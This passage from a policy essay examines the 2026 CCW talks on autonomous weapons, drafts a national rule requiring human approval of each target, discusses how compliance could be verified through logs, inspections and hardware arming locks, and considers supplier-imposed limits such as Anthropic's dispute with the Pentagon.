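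States accepted neither when they reached their decision on 20 November 2026, the last scheduled day of the conference. The experts will continue drafting rules until 2028, but states did not agree to negotiate a protocol. Whether the rules should be legally binding will depend on what the experts recommend, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

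The United States and Russia both argue that existing law is enough, Reuters reported in March in an article carried by ThePrint. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

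China's short statement at the same meeting supported developing rules within the CCW and a next step acceptable to everyone, without committing to a particular outcome. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations, and it opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Austria wanted negotiations to start at once. It regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and it warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not settle the remaining issues.

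Many states support a treaty, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement there. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that accepted the draft elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 that had joined a statement a year earlier. The count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, made by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots during the conference, is higher because it measures support for binding rules in general.

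States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 landmine treaty. They would get a stronger text sooner, probably without the United States or Russia. Russia says moving to another forum would be counterproductive, and a treaty among countries that build few such weapons would have less effect on the battlefield. Still, the landmine treaty helped even though some military powers stayed out.

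A state that wants semi-autonomous use as its default can bind its own forces to that rule now, without waiting for either route, and offer its wording to the experts before 2028.

### Wording a national rule

A short rule for weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, but cannot understand context, might read as follows:

1. No one may use such a weapon to attack a target unless a person has approved that target or a current exception covers the attack.
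2. A person approves a target by examining current information about it and its surroundings, and then deciding that the weapon may attack it. Choosing a type of target or an area is not approval.
3. An approval ends when its time limit passes, when the weapon loses track of the target, or when anyone in the chain of command withdraws it.
4. Only the official named in this rule may grant an exception. Every exception must state the weapon, software version, targets, area and reason why approval is impossible, and must end within 60 days.
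5. No exception may cover attacks on people.

The second clause is the most important, because without it an army could call almost any human act approval. In the case of the scattered formation, it lets the operator approve five tanks together while looking at all five, but the approval does not extend to a sixth that joins them. The third clause ends the approval for any tank that drives out of view. Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper for the German parliament, treats understanding of the system, foreseeable effects, monitoring and an effective chance to intervene as criteria for human control. Those criteria suit the training and equipment requirements that go with the rule, but they would not replace the second clause, because an operator could meet all of them while watching a weapon choose its own targets.

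Drafters must also decide who judges whether a weapon "cannot understand context". If the military service that owns the weapon decides, it could use a favourable demonstration of a new vision model to remove the weapon from the rule entirely. A safer approach is to presume that the rule covers every weapon until the official who grants exceptions accepts test results showing that the weapon can understand context for a stated task and place.

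#### Whether "identify" narrows the scope

An earlier draft of the CCW text covered systems that could identify *or* select a target and then engage it. The December version covers only systems that can identify, select *and* engage a target. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes the January 2026 meeting at which In den Bosch presented the December changes to observers.

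Read literally, the new wording covers fewer weapons, because a system has to identify, select and engage a target. The maker of a radar-hunting munition could argue that people identified the target when they loaded the library of enemy signals, and that the munition only selects and engages. The December draft partly blocks this argument by adding that a human setting the target's parameters does not exclude a weapon from the definition. But people could still dispute where identifying stops and selecting starts, and engineers divide those steps differently in every system. A national rule should leave out the word "identify", as the American Directive and the ICRC do.

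#### Capability or use

The definition in paragraph 25 of the September report depends on what a system is capable of. In den Bosch said that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. That choice prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the definition by describing a munition as mainly semi-autonomous.

The phrase "operating together" also has a drawback. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari points out that modern weapons draw on networks in which one sensor may find the target, a separate program may process the data and a third system may fire. Their roles can change from one strike to the next. The December draft covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Under the looser "operating together", a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of an autonomous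 weapon merely because it is capable of contributing to a strike, and a state might then have to give it a full legal review. In den Bosch told the group that the two phrases mean the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

It would be better to regulate both what a weapon can do and how it is used than to regulate only one. A ban based on capability would prohibit the munition over the valley even if its owner always used the semi-autonomous setting, and might also prohibit any armed drone that an engineer could convert with an update. A rule based only on use would forbid the right thing, but outsiders could not see whether an army was following it. The ban should therefore cover striking without approval, and if a weapon can strike that way, the army should have to register it, test it, keep its logs and lock the autonomous setting. For networks, the unit that releases the weapon should have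 the duty to obtain approval, whichever sensor found the target.

The rule above would cover anti-vehicle mines, which many armies still stock. A state that wants to exempt them should say so in a separate sentence, so that soldiers don't have to guess.

#### Who grants exceptions and when they end

In a small country, the defence minister could grant exceptions to the restriction. In a large country, the minister would probably sign whatever the staff had prepared, so a named general from outside the unit would be a better check. Either way, the official could report each exception to a parliamentary committee within a week, in secret if necessary.

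A ship's crew cannot ask for permission when missiles are 80 seconds away, so defences against such attacks need a standing exception granted in peacetime. Sixty days would be too short. A year is more sensible, provided the exception also ends with any software change that testers have not yet cleared. The fourth clause would need a second time limit for these weapons, and the rule itself should list the weapons that get the longer limit, because the armed services will want to add to the list.

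Parliament can put the default of semi-autonomous use, the ban on exceptions for attacks on people, and the maximum length of an exception in a statute, so that a defence minister cannot waive them under short-term pressure. Numbers that depend on the weapon, such as how many seconds an approval lasts, belong in a directive that officials can revise quickly. In a treaty, states could agree on the default and the permitted categories of exception, leave the decision in each case to national officials, and require them to notify the other parties that an exception exists.

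### Checking compliance when the difference is a setting

Compliance with this restriction would be hard to verify. Arms inspectors can count missiles or measure a launcher, but the same munition can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its software. Even if inspectors found that the software always waits for approval, an engineer could load a different version an hour later. Inspectors also couldn't tell from the damage whether anyone had approved a strike.

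The CCW texts offer little help. The December draft encourages states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, as far as security and commercial secrecy allow, and leaves each state to investigate incidents through its own internal mechanisms. In September, the chair trimmed a paragraph to avoid "interfering in internal matters". Türkiye also stated for the record that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Armies have a serious reason to keep source code secret, because an enemy who has it can work out how to fool the weapon.

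Logs are the best evidence of what happened, but the army under suspicion holds them. An investigator can still check them against records that are harder to falsify. Suppose a unit drew 500 munitions from the depot, used 420 and returned 80. If its logs contain only 390 flights, the unit has to explain the other 30. Some may have crashed on launch, but the unit cannot hide unapproved strikes just by leaving them out of the log.

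An army can also keep a log secret until an investigation and still prove that it has not edited the log since recording it. Each day it computes a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposits the code with a neutral body. If an investigation follows, the army hands over the log and the investigators compute the hash again. If the codes match, the log has not changed since the deposit, though the army could have omitted or falsified entries before then.

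Inspections work better for checking stocks than strikes. If 5% of a stock of 1,000 munitions carry software without the lock, an inspector who examines 59 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.95^59 is about 0.05. This holds only if nobody can reload the software between the announcement of the visit and the inspection. A cheating army would use that time to install software with the lock.

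Designers can make cheating harder by building the need for operator approval into the hardware. The warhead could have its own arming circuit that works only after it receives a coded message from an operator's console that names the tracked target. After that, the munition can complete the attack even if jamming cuts the link. To let the munition strike without approval, the army would have to replace a part, and inspectors or enemy engineers examining wreckage might notice. A determined army could still build a console that approves everything automatically. Weapons with a standing exception would need a second way to arm the circuit, which would then need guarding. Even so, the circuit would prevent accidents like the one in which a Patriot crew forgot that its system was in automatic mode.

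Declarations are easy to make and weak, but they can still help if they are specific. If a state publicly declares that all its loitering munitions need human approval, journalists, allies and its own soldiers can hold it to that, which they can't do with a declaration that it uses AI "responsibly".

Incident reports can provide evidence that the army does not control. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators inferred from the missing antennas that nobody had been steering the drone. If a munition has an antenna, investigators can't tell from that alone whether someone was steering it. The reports are also a biased sample. If 100 unapproved strikes hit 99 tanks and one bus, only the bus strike is likely to be investigated, so a state could break the rule for months before anyone outside noticed.

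Opponents of a treaty can argue that honest states would bind themselves while others cheated. They have a point, because a state that cheated would gain a real advantage in heavy jamming, and the usual arms control remedy of catching cheats early is not available here. But much of IHL has the same weakness. Nobody can inspect whether a pilot weighed civilian harm before dropping a bomb, yet armies still train pilots to do it and sometimes punish those who do not. This weakness is a reason to expect less from a treaty than from a national rule, because a state's own military police, auditors and courts can demand the complete logs. It is also a reason to keep exceptions few, so that an investigator who finds an unapproved strike has few possible justifications to check.

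### Restrictions set by suppliers

A company that sells AI to an army can try to restrict by contract how the army uses it. The largest test so far is the dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

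Two courts, applying different laws, have reached different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

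The courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier. Neither ruling settles whether an army may let a weapon strike without human approval. The government refused restrictions, but that does not show that it planned to use Claude that way.

There is a good case for letting suppliers set limits, because the company that trained a model often knows best where it fails and may see an army giving it a task that nobody has tested. A supplier also has leverage over a buyer that cannot get the model elsewhere. But a company's managers answer to its owners, not to voters, and a government can reasonably object to a private firm deciding which lawful operations its forces may carry out. If every supplier wrote its own definition of an autonomous weapon, a munition built from four companies' products might fall under four different rules.

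The security argument has some force for weapons. If a supplier can change a model remotely, the army may end up flying a version it has never tested, and a supplier that can switch the model off can do so during a battle. Both sides could avoid this by fixing the software version at the time of sale and writing any restriction into the contract, where a court can read it. The supplier would then lose its power to intervene later, which it saw as part of the protection.

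Supplier limits are also easy to get round. An army can buy from a competitor or train its own model, and the small image-recognition programs inside most loitering munitions do not come from companies like Anthropic. Once a munition is in the air without a communications link, its supplier cannot see what it attacks. A contract can delay or discourage a legal use while the supplier is hard to replace. A contract would be more useful as an addition to a public rule, with the supplier agreeing to build the approval lock and the army agreeing to leave it in place.
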